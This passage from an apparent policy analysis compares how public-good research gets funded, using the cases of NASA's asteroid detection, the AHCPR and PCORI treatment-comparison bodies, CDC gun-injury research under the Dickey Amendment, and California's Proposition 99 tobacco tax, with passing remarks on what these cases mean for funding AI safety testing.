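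Progress towards this goal is hard to measure precisely because astronomers have to estimate the total number of objects from the part of the sky they have searched. The 2014 audit reported that NASA had found about 10 per cent of the objects, while the 2025 audit gives 24 per cent for the same month. Astronomers had probably revised their estimate of the total between the two audits.

The 2005 law provided no money for the search it required. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration.

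| Fiscal year | President's request | Total spending | Part spent on finding and studying asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
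| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 59.0 |

NASA at first spent $3 million to $5 million a year on its asteroid search, which began in 1998. In fiscal 2023 its planetary defence office had $135.5 million, and in fiscal 2025 the search programme had $41 million, not counting a new space telescope. Complete totals for 2024 to 2026 are harder to establish, partly because NASA's fiscal 2027 budget request left out what the agency actually spent in the last completed year, as The Planetary Society's *Missing funding data* points out.

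### What moved the budget

Frightening events changed policy more than spending. The impacts on Jupiter helped prompt the 1994 request, but NASA took four years to set up an office and then gave it very little money. In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The search budget doubled the next fiscal year, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled its request for that year before the explosion. Congress voted on the money afterwards, so the explosion may have made the increase easier to pass.

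Committed legislators also did more to set goals than to fund them. The 2005 law is named after George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee when it made its request in 1994. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, sponsored it. Both were policy entrepreneurs of the kind Wilson described, and they faced no industry campaign, but spending stayed below $4 million a year for most of the five years after the law passed.

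The first large increase came in the president's request for fiscal 2011. The National Academies had just concluded in a report that NASA would miss the 2020 deadline for lack of money. NASA cited the report, but also said the search would find asteroids for people to visit. The Obama administration was cancelling a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and needed another destination. The next big increase, for fiscal 2014, accompanied a plan to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore, and NASA again said the search would help.

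Dreier concludes that human spaceflight was the main reason for both increases. A NASA Office of Inspector General summary attributes the programme's expansion to the 2005 law. Dreier's explanation fits the dates better, since the law had been in force for five years before the White House asked for more money. But it relies on two coincidences in timing and on NASA's stated reasons, which the agency may have chosen to please the president. The law and the National Academies report probably made the search easy to fund once NASA had another use for it.

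The first increase also reached NASA late. The president requested $20.8 million for fiscal 2011, but a stopgap law funded the government for the whole year and the search got $7.8 million. Stopgap laws have since held back CAISI's budget in the same way. Once the larger budget arrived, the search kept most of it. In 2017 NASA abandoned the plan to move an asteroid, but by 2019 the search was receiving more than it had when the plan began.

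The next increase came from local interests. In fiscal 2017 and 2018 Congress gave planetary defence a total of $36 million more than the president had requested. Most of this went to DART, a spacecraft designed to hit an asteroid and change its path. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland managed the project and had no other planetary mission to lead after the one it was finishing. Dreier thinks this explains Congress's sudden interest. DART worked in 2022, but it did not find asteroids. Between 2016 and 2018 total spending on planetary defence rose by half, while the part for finding and studying asteroids fell by a fifth.

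Auditors had a slower effect. The 2014 audit found one NASA official overseeing dozens of grants and contracts, and partly as a result, NASA created a planetary defence office in 2016. In 2020 the auditors recommended that NASA ask for enough money to meet the 2005 goal, and NASA later committed to a space telescope. But in May 2025 only one full-time civil servant still ran the office, with help from a contractor and part-time staff.

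### The delays to NEO Surveyor

That telescope, NEO Surveyor, is NASA's main hope of reaching the 2005 goal. Many asteroids reflect little light, but sunlight warms them and the telescope will detect their heat. It will also look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the dangerous objects over 140 metres within five years, and hopes to reach 90 per cent in 10 to 12 years. Even if all goes well, NASA will meet the goal almost two decades late.

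The telescope's designers entered it in NASA's competitions for planetary science missions. It never won, because judges compared it with missions designed mainly to answer scientific questions. The project advanced only after planetary defence got its own budget line, and in 2019 NASA announced that it would build the telescope.

The project still had to compete for money. NASA did not provide the funding the project requested for fiscal 2021, which lengthened the schedule. In May 2021 NASA expected the telescope to cost between $896 million and $991 million and to launch in the first half of 2026. NASA estimated that the project would need $174.2 million in fiscal 2023, but it received $90 million. In November 2022 NASA adopted a new plan that set the cost at $1.595 billion and the launch for no later than June 2028.

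An $84 million shortfall in one year therefore helped to add at least $600 million to the total. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes the new plan to funding constraints, not design problems, though some of the difference may reflect an optimistic first estimate, which NASA had labelled preliminary. Delay raises costs because a project must employ its specialists for longer and renegotiate its contracts. Two renegotiations added $136 million.

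Competition inside NASA seems to be behind much of this delay. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes an internal NASA study from 2023, which found that planetary defence had lost out to prominent projects such as the Perseverance rover and a plan to bring rocks back from Mars. NASA never released the study because it expected senior managers to object. The scientists who help set NASA's priorities have mostly preferred planetary research to work with a practical purpose. They could hold back asteroid detection without opposing it, because they wanted other things from the same budget and were better organised than the people an asteroid might kill.

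Later difficulties had other causes. A 2023 law capped most federal spending that Congress sets each year, and NASA gave the project no reserves until fiscal 2025. *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (July 2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described detector faults and a test chamber that needed extra cleaning. These problems used up spare time but did not change the official cost or launch deadline. The project also moved $35 million from its 2026 budget into 2025 to rebuild its reserves, and reported that they would be low again in 2026 and 2027. NASA is working towards a launch in September 2027, nine months before the deadline.

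### Was the search worth its cost?

NASA's own estimates of how often impacts happen, which the NASA Office of Inspector General published in 2014, allow a rough comparison of the danger with the budget. The expected loss in an average year is

(deaths per impact ÷ years between impacts) × value of a life

NASA estimated that an object more than 1 kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every million years. If such an impact would kill a quarter of humanity, including 85 million Americans, the average is 85 American deaths a year. At the $10 million per life that American policymakers use, the expected loss is $850 million a year, more than 200 times what NASA spent annually on the search for asteroids in the 2000s.

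Finding an asteroid saves lives only if somebody can then deflect it, and NASA has so far deflected only a much smaller one that was no threat. But if a warning gave people even a one in ten chance of preventing the impact, the early search was still worth about 20 times its cost, counting only the benefit to Americans. The search could have finished sooner with a larger budget.

By the same method, the case for finding 140-metre objects is weaker. NASA expects one that size or larger to hit about every 5,000 years. In 2020 an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide passed inside the Moon's orbit, and an impact would have flattened buildings more than 20 kilometres away. A circle with a 20-kilometre radius, placed at random on the Earth, contains about 20,000 people on average, because so much of the surface is ocean or empty land. If all of them died, the average loss would be four lives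 a year worldwide, valued at $40 million. NASA's planetary defence budget in 2023 was more than three times that.

This figure is too low for the whole search because it leaves out property damage, waves from ocean impacts and the greater harm from objects several hundred metres wide. Undiscovered objects over 1 kilometre wide may matter even more. If the undiscovered 5 per cent pose 5 per cent of the original danger, they account for about 100 expected deaths a year worldwide, 25 times as many as in the 140-metre example. The new telescope could find some of them while it looks for smaller ones.

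About 96 per cent of those 100 expected deaths would be outside the United States, although American taxpayers pay for the telescope. Samuelson's rule adds up the benefits to everyone, but a member of Congress has reason to count only the benefits to voters, so a programme that is good for the world can look expensive to the country that pays for it. Private donors have not filled the gap. In 2014 the B612 Foundation, a charity, had an agreement with NASA for help in developing a privately funded infrared telescope, but it never launched one.

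### How far the comparison goes

Asteroid detection has organised supporters and no organised opponents. SciTechDaily's *NASA’s NEO Surveyor Takes First Steps Toward Saving Earth From Asteroids* lists the companies and universities working on the telescope, including BAE Systems, the Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah and groups in California and Colorado. SpaceX has a launch contract worth about $100 million. These organisations know what they would lose if NASA cancelled the project, so the case shows what happens when a project with widely spread benefits also brings concentrated benefits to a few groups.

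The search also benefits from the popularity of NASA's other science. The president proposed cutting the agency's science budget by 47 per cent for fiscal 2026. Tens of thousands of people joined a campaign against the cuts, and Congress reduced that budget by only 1 per cent, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The group has an interest in crediting its own campaign, and many legislators already had reason to protect NASA jobs in their states. The president asked for a similar cut for fiscal 2027. CAISI has no comparable public following, and its work supports far fewer jobs.

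Asteroid detection was easier to fund than AI safety for other reasons too. By Dreier's count, planetary defence took only about 0.7 per cent of NASA's budget in fiscal 2019, even after a decade of growth. Astronomers broadly agree on what to look for and how, so Congress could write a target into law and auditors could report how far NASA had missed it. No one has a similar count of the dangers in AI models. Astronomers can also predict an asteroid's orbit for decades, so most of the search needs doing only once, while AI testers must start again when a developer releases a new model.

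## Research on medical treatments and gun injuries, cut after organised opposition

In 1996 Congress cut funding for two kinds of medical research that had angered organised groups. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), which studied how well treatments work, lost about a fifth of its budget after back surgeons campaigned to abolish it. After a campaign by the National Rifle Association (NRA), Congress also cut $2.6 million from the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the amount the CDC had spent on gun-injury research the year before. Both kinds of research produce public goods, as asteroid detection does, but unlike asteroid detection, they could harm some groups' interests by reducing surgeons' income or strengthening the case for gun control.

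### A guideline on back pain

Congress created AHCPR in 1989 with little opposition. Supporters hoped that finding out which common treatments worked best would make medicine cheaper without harming patients. The agency, renamed AHRQ in 1999, began to fund research teams in 1990, according to its own timeline. A Washington Post article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1995) reports that each of the agency's 20 teams studied one condition, such as cataracts or back pain, by reviewing published studies and searching insurance records for links between treatments and results.

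Some of this research had no likely commercial sponsor. One trial compared homemade and commercial rehydration drinks for children with diarrhoea. Families everywhere could use the answer, but no company could profit from showing that the homemade drink was as good.

AHCPR also paid panels of experts to write guidelines for doctors. Jaggar (1995) estimated in *Practice Guidelines*, her testimony for Congress's audit office, that the work cost about $6 million a year, less than 4 per cent of the agency's budget. The panel on low back pain had 23 members, four of them surgeons. Its guideline, published in December 1994, recommended treatment without surgery for most acute cases. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1995), Senator Jay Rockefeller cited the agency's finding that about 90 per cent of low back problems go away by themselves in about a month. Americans were spending more than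 $20 billion a year on these problems.

One of the research teams had also reviewed the evidence on spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the spine. It found no evidence to support the operation and reported that complications were common. Richard Deyo, the doctor who led the team, later described the dispute in a set of slides, *Hope or Hype*. He wrote that fusion was the fastest-growing back operation, that the screws added $13,000 to the cost of each operation, and that the team had recommended randomised trials.

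Doctors were free to ignore the guideline, but the surgeons worried that insurers would act on it. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR* quotes the journalist Shannon Brownlee, who says they feared that Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, might start paying for some back operations only when patients took part in a trial. If the trial showed that surgery was no better than other treatments, Medicare might stop paying altogether, and private insurers would probably do the same.

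### The surgeons' campaign

*AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003) gives the fullest account of what followed, and The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* reprints its passage on the surgeons. The North American Spine Society, a professional association, formed a committee to answer Deyo's team. In a 1994 letter to the journal *Spine*, the committee criticised the team's methods, warned that insurers might use the conclusions to restrict fusions, and accused AHCPR of wasting taxpayers' money.

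Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon from Virginia, then founded the Center for Patient Advocacy to lobby Congress. Deyo says that Kahanovitz also sat on the spine society's board. The Center organised a letter-writing campaign against AHCPR, while Kahanovitz used personal contacts to win over four Republican congressmen. One of them, Henry Bonilla of Texas, had a staff member who was Kahanovitz's patient. Meanwhile, Sofamor Danek, a spinal device maker, sued to block the guideline.

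The surgeons reasonably argued that without good trials of an operation, a review of existing studies cannot show that it fails. That is a reason to run the trials, as Deyo's team had recommended, but the campaign aimed to close one of the few agencies likely to fund them.

*The messenger under attack* (Deyo, Psaty and colleagues, 1997) compares the back surgery episode with attacks on researchers who had studied blood-pressure drugs and chemical sensitivity. Several of its writers had been targets of the attacks it describes, so the account is partisan. Gray, Gusmano and Collins give much the same account of the back surgery episode but put more weight on politics and the agency's own choices.

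Eye surgeons had already criticised AHCPR's research on cataract operations in 1993, but they never tried to have the agency closed. They stopped criticising it when its data helped them to rebut a government study that had alleged widespread unnecessary surgery, and to persuade a consulting firm to withdraw a guideline that some insurers had used to refuse payment.

By 1995 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and were looking for programmes to cut. A House list of 140 such programmes included AHCPR. The agency was also mistakenly associated with President Clinton's plan for universal health insurance, which had failed the year before. The Senate Budget Committee justified a 75 per cent cut by claiming that the agency would have been the plan's main administrator. The Washington Post pointed out that the plan gave AHCPR no official role.

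Gray, Gusmano and Collins argue that AHCPR's supporters had unintentionally made the agency vulnerable. In the late 1980s, the supporters set out to make this research more visible and more relevant to policy. The strategy worked, and AHCPR's appropriation grew from $98 million in 1990 to $159 million in 1995. But research that can change what Medicare pays for attracts opponents, and when an agency promises to save money, people ask how much it has saved.

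Jaggar found that primary care doctors made little use of the earliest guidelines, and one doctor said a full guideline took about five hours to read. Bonilla complained to the House that the agency had spent more than $775 million and produced only 15 guidelines. That works out at $52 million each, but his total included all the agency's research. Jaggar estimated that a guideline cost about $2 million.

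The surgeons' campaign was therefore only one of the causes of the crisis. It gave legislators who already distrusted the agency a medical reason to abolish it, and it probably did more damage in 1995 than it could have done in 1993.

### From abolition to a cut of a fifth

The House Budget Committee proposed abolishing AHCPR in May 1995. On 3 August, Sam Johnson, another of Kahanovitz's Texan allies, proposed on the House floor to take $60 million from the agency, about half of what the bill provided, and spend it on schools and vocational education. This was a compromise, as his original amendment would have removed all the agency's funding.

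The compromise made the cut hard to oppose. According to the record of the debate in Congress, the Democrat David Obey warned that without AHCPR's research legislators could not find waste in Medicare and would hurt the elderly. But he accepted the amendment because it helped vocational education, and said the House and Senate would have to repair the damage later. The House approved the amendment late that evening without a recorded vote. Johnson's first proposal would have given AHCPR no money at all, and Deyo's slides mistakenly describe this as the House bill.

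The next day the House passed the whole spending bill by 219 votes to 208. According to the official bulletin *Congressional Affairs*, the bill gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, an extra $642 million. That was four times AHCPR's entire budget. Congress was evidently willing to pay for medical research, particularly research that might lead to new treatments. Manufacturers lobby for their new drugs, but there is usually no comparable sponsor for a finding that an old operation is unnecessary.

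After professional societies lobbied for the agency, the Senate restored much of the money. AHCPR's *Appropriation History Table* (1998) gives the figures below, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 158.0 | 154.4 |
| 1995 | 171.4 | 159.4 |
| 1996 | 193.5 | 125.2 |
| 1997 | 143.8 | 143.5 |
| 1998 | 149.0 | 146.4 |

The final law cut AHCPR's budget by 21 per cent, though an agency spokeswoman told Managed Care, a trade magazine, that it had been "cut in half", which better describes the House amendment. Researchers also lost money because Congress finished the 1996 budget more than six months late. AHCPR had been reducing their grants since September and could restore only about half of those reductions. The president's next request for the agency was a quarter lower than his last one, so the campaign seems to have changed what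 even the agency's own side asked for.

AHCPR then stopped taking a direct part in developing guidelines, the work that had drawn opposition. Clifton Gaus, the agency's head, told a House subcommittee in April 1996 that it would instead supply evidence to doctors' societies, health plans and other private groups that wrote their own, according to an AHCPR newsletter. This gave those groups a reason to defend the agency. In June a House subcommittee cut $19 million from the agency's budget and restored the money the same day, after what Gaus (1996) called a strong show of support from the health care industry.

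In 1999 Congress renamed the agency the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), removing the word "policy", and approved $205 million for the following year. By then its budget had fully recovered, but the guidelines did not return. Some health plan representatives had told Jaggar that they would worry about a conflict of interest if only doctors' associations wrote guidelines. In *Newtered*, Brownlee reports that many surgeons ignored the back pain guideline and that the number of spinal fusions kept rising.

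### Stable money, with conditions

In 2010 the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, created a second body to compare treatments, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI). It is a nonprofit organisation outside the government. Its money comes from a trust fund, a government account that holds revenue reserved for one purpose and pays it out over several years. The Treasury puts in a set sum each year, and health insurers and employers who insure their own staff pay a fee:

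fee = average number of people covered × amount per person

The IRS guide *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)* lists the fee as $3.84 per person for insurance years that ended between October 2025 and September 2026. An employer with 1,000 people in its health plan owed $3,840. The previous year's fee was $3.47 per person (IRS, 2025). The fee rises with projected health spending per person, so Congress does not have to vote for each increase.

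The fee addresses free riding because every insurer and self-insured employer has to pay it, and the cost is spread so thinly that few people have much reason to fight it. Like California's tobacco tax, it raises revenue that the law reserves for a stated purpose. It still needs renewing. According to EY's *New amount for PCORI fee calculation increases to $3.84 per covered life* (2025), the original fee expired in September 2019, and Congress extended it that December for another ten years.

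In return for this stability, Congress gave affected industries seats on the institute's board. Of the 21 seats, the 2010 law reserved three for makers of drugs, devices and diagnostic tests, three for insurers and employers, seven for doctors, hospitals and other providers (including at least one surgeon), and three for patients and consumers. Industry therefore helped choose what to study, although makers of drugs and devices could not outvote everyone else.

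The law also bars PCORI from issuing treatment guidelines or recommending what insurers should cover. PCORI may not use a fixed price for a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life, weighted by how healthy the patient is) to decide which treatments are cost-effective. If a new drug costs $100,000 more than an old one and gives patients an extra half-year in full health, it costs $200,000 per quality-adjusted life year. PCORI can report the extra half-year, but it can't use a limit of, say, $150,000 to conclude that the drug isn't cost-effective.

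Manufacturers had an interest in this rule, but disability groups also supported it. These groups object that quality-adjusted life years assign less value to extending a disabled person's life, and Congress wrote their objection into the law. The 2019 extension relaxed the restrictions slightly by letting PCORI's studies collect data on treatment costs.

Congress thus gave up much of what had made AHCPR attractive in 1989, when supporters wanted to use evidence to reduce spending. The loss is limited because PCORI publishes its results, and others can compare them with the prices of treatments. But PCORI makes no recommendations to Medicare, and doctors who want guidelines must look elsewhere. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have approved the trust fund without these limits.

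### The two bodies in 2025 and 2026

AHRQ still depends on appropriations, and House Republicans have repeatedly tried to abolish it, even after it changed its name and stopped issuing guidelines. A 2015 article posted by Boise State University says that three consecutive chairmen of the responsible House subcommittee had supported abolishing it. That year's bill would have closed the agency and given NIH another $1.1 billion, according to The Cancer Letter's *House Spending Bill to Eliminate AHRQ While Adding $1.1 Billion to NIH* (2015), but AHRQ survived.

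In spring 2025 the health department dismissed much of AHRQ's staff and announced that it would merge the agency into a new office. The House's spending bill for fiscal 2026 would also have eliminated the agency (Becker's Hospital Review, *GOP lawmakers uphold NIH funding*). In January 2026 the two chambers agreed to keep funding it, according to Carroll and Caplan in *Situation Report*, a newsletter from the health researchers' association AcademyHealth. In the final law, Congress also rejected a 40 per cent cut to NIH that the president had requested (BioCentury, *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts*, 2026).

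PCORI had an easier 2025 because its fee continued and it did not depend on Congress's annual budget. It also employs its own staff, so the health department could not dismiss them. In 2026, however, House appropriators proposed a fiscal 2027 bill under which the PCORI trust fund's money for that year would be "permanently rescinded". METAvivor (2026), a charity for people with advanced breast cancer, objected to this clause, and AcademyHealth protested that the bill would also abolish AHRQ.

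Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, when the government was still funded by a stopgap law. Losing the trust fund would also hurt AHRQ, which receives part of the fund's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) Budget*.

A trust fund therefore makes a programme harder to cut, because opponents have to pass a law to stop the money. But they only have to do this once, and they can put the measure in a bill that funds hundreds of other programmes. PCORI's funding may next be at risk in 2029, when Congress can end the fee by not renewing it.

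### Gun-injury research and the Dickey Amendment

In 1993 a study funded by the CDC found that keeping a gun at home was associated with nearly three times the risk of a homicide there. The NRA accused the CDC of using science to promote gun control and pressed Congress to close its injury centre. Congress kept the centre, but in 1996 it adopted the Dickey Amendment, named after Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican. The amendment barred the centre from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control".

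Congress also took $2.6 million from the centre's budget and later returned the same sum for research on brain injuries, so the cut hardly showed in the centre's total budget. The amount removed matched the amount spent on gun research, which is better evidence of a targeted cut than anything in AHCPR's budget.

The amendment allowed research but did not define where research ended and advocacy began. An official who approved a study of gun storage could not know whether a hostile congressman would call its findings propaganda, and after the loss of the $2.6 million, had reason to fear for the agency's funding if he did. The CDC largely stopped funding such research. Congress extended the restriction to NIH for fiscal 2012. By then Dickey had changed his mind and was calling for research on gun violence.

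Olson's theory fits the surgeons better than the NRA. Each surgeon had a lot to lose, but most of the NRA's millions of members would lose nothing from a medical study. The NRA attracted some of them with magazines, insurance and other selective incentives. It could also appeal to their belief that a constitutional right was in danger.

Funding returned after 17 people died in a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. The next month Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Democrats won control of the House that autumn, and Congress provided $25 million for fiscal 2020, split equally between the CDC and NIH. The Dickey Amendment stayed in force. Congress kept the funding at $25 million a year through fiscal 2025, so inflation reduced its value.

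In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many of the injury centre's staff and proposed closing it. *Senate and House committees reject plan to eliminate CDC Injury Center* reports that the White House budget office also froze money for the centre until August, and that both chambers of Congress rejected the closure for fiscal 2026. Appropriations alone could not protect the research, because officials could delay money that Congress had already approved.

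### Measuring the shortfall by death toll

David Stark and Nigam Shah tried to measure how far gun-injury research had fallen behind in a paper published in *JAMA*, a medical journal, in 2017. They took the 30 leading causes of death in the United States and counted the federal research money and scientific publications devoted to each from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted a line relating research funding to the death rate:

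log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

Here a and b are the numbers that best fit all 30 causes. The line shows the funding a cause would receive if the government treated it like others that kill as many people. On this basis, gun violence should have received about $1.4 billion over the period. It received $22 million, or 1.6 per cent of the prediction. Researchers had published about 1,700 papers on it, against a predicted 39,000. Gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but received less than 1 per cent as much funding.

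Small errors in the method cannot explain a gap this large, but the method cannot show what caused it. Only falls received less funding relative to deaths than guns did, and no lobby opposes research on falls. Most injuries from falls and shootings need no new drug, so research on both may be underfunded partly because medical research concentrates on diseases. The Dickey Amendment probably widened the gap for guns, but Stark and Shah's figures cannot show by how much.

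Their line also describes how the government divides its money, which may differ from how it should. Samuelson's rule depends on what the next dollar would achieve, and researchers may have little idea how to treat a disease that kills many people. Counting deaths probably understates the case for gun research, since gun victims tend to be much younger than people who die of sepsis. The search terms may also have missed gun research that was classified under suicide or crime, and research that states and foundations funded.

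The method works only for dangers that already kill many people. It would predict almost no funding for asteroid detection, and it cannot predict what the government should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, because AI catastrophes have no past death toll.

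## California's tobacco tax and the fight over its earmarked money

In 1988 Californians passed Proposition 99, a ballot initiative, which is a law that citizens put directly to voters by collecting signatures. It added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and specified how the state should divide the money. The tax raised more than $600 million a year, and a fifth of that was reserved for discouraging smoking. Within three years, legislators were spending some of the anti-smoking money on medical care. Tobacco companies wanted the anti-smoking programme to lose its money, and organisations representing doctors and hospitals wanted to receive it.

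### The price of a coalition

*Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000) reports that the tobacco lobby had blocked at least 36 attempts in the legislature to raise the tax since 1967. Stanton Glantz is not neutral, since he campaigned against smoking for decades and a research programme funded by the tax supported his work. But the book's account of the industry's plans draws on internal documents that tobacco companies had to release in a lawsuit.

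The American Lung Association, the American Cancer Society and an environmental group led the campaign. Curt Mekemson of the Lung Association insisted on fixed percentages because he expected legislators to raid prevention money "whenever short term crises emerge". The table shows that the planned shares changed a good deal before the vote. The final shares come from FindLaw's *California Code, Revenue and Taxation Code*, and the last column applies them to $600 million.

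| Use of the money | Bill that failed in May 1987 | Campaign's draft, June 1987 | Proposition 99 | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and doctors, for patients who cannot pay | 27.5% | 20% | 45% (hospitals 35%, doctors 10%) | $270 million |
| Education to prevent and reduce smoking | 47.5% | 20% | 20% | $120 million |
| Research on tobacco-related disease | 15% | 5% | 5% | $30 million |
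| Environment | 10% | 5% | 5% | $30 million |
| Any of these uses, as the legislature chose | None | 50% | 25% | $150 million |

In October 1987 the campaign gave medical care its extra 25 percentage points, worth $150 million a year. The campaign needed nearly 600,000 valid signatures and hoped that the California Medical Association and the state's hospital association would help pay for collecting them. In return for the larger share, the two associations together promised $250,000 in cash or signatures. The Medical Association had also proposed dropping the research share altogether. The hospitals kept their promise, but the Medical Association collected only 2 per cent of the signatures.

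The industry's documents suggest that lobbying was one reason. In 1987 a lobbying firm working for the tobacco companies set out to keep the Medical Association's money out of the campaign. It met the association's leaders around the state, encouraged members to complain, and arranged for hostile bills to be drafted and leaked to the association. In September the firm reported that the association would give the campaign $25,000 at most. But the firm had a reason to exaggerate its success to its client, and the association had its own motive for staying on good terms with the industry, because it wanted above all to protect a state law that capped malpractice awards. Also that September, the association joined insurers, trial lawyers and tobacco companies in a pact on liability law.

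The association was free riding on the campaign. It had already negotiated for its members to be paid for treating poor patients if the tax passed, and if the tax failed, it would have spent almost nothing.

The tobacco industry spent $21.4 million against Proposition 99, while the campaign for it spent $1.6 million. In the industry's most effective advertisement, a police officer warned that the tax would cause a wave of smuggling and violence, and support fell from 72 to 58 per cent in about six weeks. Campaigners then discovered that the officer had a desk job and had played a murderer in a Hollywood film. Television stations reported the story, the industry withdrew the advertisement, and the measure passed with 58 per cent of the vote. Polls for both sides found that education was the most popular use of the money and payments to doctors the least popular.

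### Back to the legislature

Proposition 99 put money into separate accounts, but legislators still had to pass laws to spend it and to choose who would run the programmes. The campaign's manager proposed to keep the coalition together for $8,000 a month to protect education and research programmes worth $150 million a year. The members refused, and each decided to rely on its own lobbyists, who also had other business with the same legislators. Several members had assumed that winning the vote settled the matter.

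The tobacco industry's spending on political contributions and lobbying in California rose from about $274,000 in 1985–86 to $4.1 million in 1989–90. In January 1989 its consultants listed the education and research money as the "major trouble spots" in the governor's budget. Their long-term aim was to end the earmarking and move the revenue into the state's general fund. A tobacco distributor also sued to overturn the tax, but the state Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case in 1991.

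Governor George Deukmejian made the first attempt to misuse the money. His 1989 budget gave education and research their full shares, but it cut $358 million from county health care for the poor and replaced most of that with tobacco tax revenue. The measure barred the state from using the new money to replace existing spending. The Medical Association objected loudly because its members would have gained nothing, and the anti-smoking groups backed the association. When the legislature's lawyers agreed that the plan was illegal, Deukmejian gave way. The alliance did not last because the association had already announced that it would seek the whole unallocated quarter for health insurance, and it later pursued the education and research money too.

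Doctors and hospitals had an advantage in that contest because they could spend new money within weeks on patients who were already waiting. The anti-smoking programme was larger than any before it, and at first it had no staff, clients or tested methods. Steve Thompson, who advised the speaker of the state Assembly on health, said it was easier to take money from "something that hasn't happened" than from a service facing cuts. Thompson became the Medical Association's chief lobbyist in 1992. The speaker, Willie Brown, had received more from tobacco companies than any other state legislator in the country. These donations do not prove that the companies bought his position, because he and Thompson had also long been committed to medical care for poor children.

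The anti-smoking groups made matters worse by agreeing to lend some of the education money to medical services. The loan set a precedent, because clinics came to depend on the money and asked for it again the next year. In 1991, Assembly Bill 99 moved a "significant fraction" of the tobacco revenue into medical services with little or no connection to tobacco (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010, *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*). In 1992 a new governor, Pete Wilson, stopped the state's anti-smoking advertisements. The Lung Association sued and won, and the advertisements returned by the end of the year on a smaller budget.

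Legislators diverted education and research money again in 1994 and 1995. This time the Lung Association and a campaign group, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, sued, and judges ruled the diversions inconsistent with the purposes of Proposition 99. Anti-smoking groups also began to criticise politicians by name in advertisements and at press conferences, which they had been reluctant to do before. The 1996 budget restored the programmes' funding, and the current statute, which repeats the original shares, took effect on 1 July that year.

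### Why the formula did not hold

The drafters had let the legislature amend the measure, including its formula, by a four-fifths vote of both chambers if the change was "consistent with its purposes". They wanted to avoid the charge that the measure was inflexible, and they thought only technical corrections could win so many votes. But the diversions appealed both to legislators friendly to the tobacco industry and to liberals who wanted more care for the poor. And because the coalition had made medical care one of the measure's purposes, supporters of a diversion could claim to be respecting the voters' wishes.

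The doctors and hospitals therefore mattered as much as the tobacco companies. Legislators could defend spending the programme's money on sick children more easily than a vote to help cigarette makers, and the industry could benefit from that spending without asking for it in public. In Olson's terms, both groups were concentrated interests. The industry wanted the programme weakened and the medical groups wanted its money, so diverting the money served both even if they agreed on nothing else.

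There was also a respectable case for the diversions. The state was running a deficit by 1989, and a spending formula written in a good year can force a government to buy advertisements while it closes clinics. Care for the uninsured was clearly valuable, while the education programme was unproven. But a state can make this argument in every bad year, and the benefits of preventing disease nearly always arrive later than the bills for treating it.

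A rule that only voters could change might have protected the money better. In 2009 the legislature asked voters to let it use money from another earmarked tobacco tax to balance the budget, and 66 per cent voted no. This is only modest evidence that voters supported the earmark, since they also rejected most of the other budget measures on the same ballot.

### Did the programme reduce smoking?

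Cigarette sales in California were already falling faster than in most states before 1989, so a simple comparison with the rest of the country would give the tax too much credit. Abadie and colleagues built a better comparison from a weighted mix of other states. They first removed states that had started their own large anti-smoking programmes or raised tobacco taxes by at least 50 cents, which left 38. They then chose weights that added up to one and made the mix resemble California before the tax in cigarette prices, past cigarette sales, beer drinking and the share of young people. Only five states received any weight, and the estimated effect in each year was

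effect = sales in California − (0.334 × Utah + 0.234 × Nevada + 0.199 × Montana + 0.164 × Colorado + 0.069 × Connecticut)

where each state's name stands for its cigarette sales per person in that year. In 1988 Californians bought 90 packs each, compared with 92 in the mix and 114 in the average of the 38 states. After that the two lines separated. By 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs a year than the mix predicted, and over the whole period from 1989 to 2000 their purchases were about a quarter lower.

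To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other 38 states as if it had passed the tax. For every state, they compared the mix's errors in predicting sales after 1988 with its errors before. California's errors grew by more than any other state's. The probability of picking the state with the largest change at random would be 1 in 39, or 2.6 per cent.

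This is good evidence that something in California reduced cigarette sales, but the estimates combine the effects of the tax, the advertisements, the school and community programmes, and the roughly 140 local smoking bans that followed. The estimates for 1999 and 2000 also include the effect of a further tax of 50 cents a pack, which voters approved in 1998. Higher prices would have reduced sales even if the state had spent none of the revenue on tobacco control.

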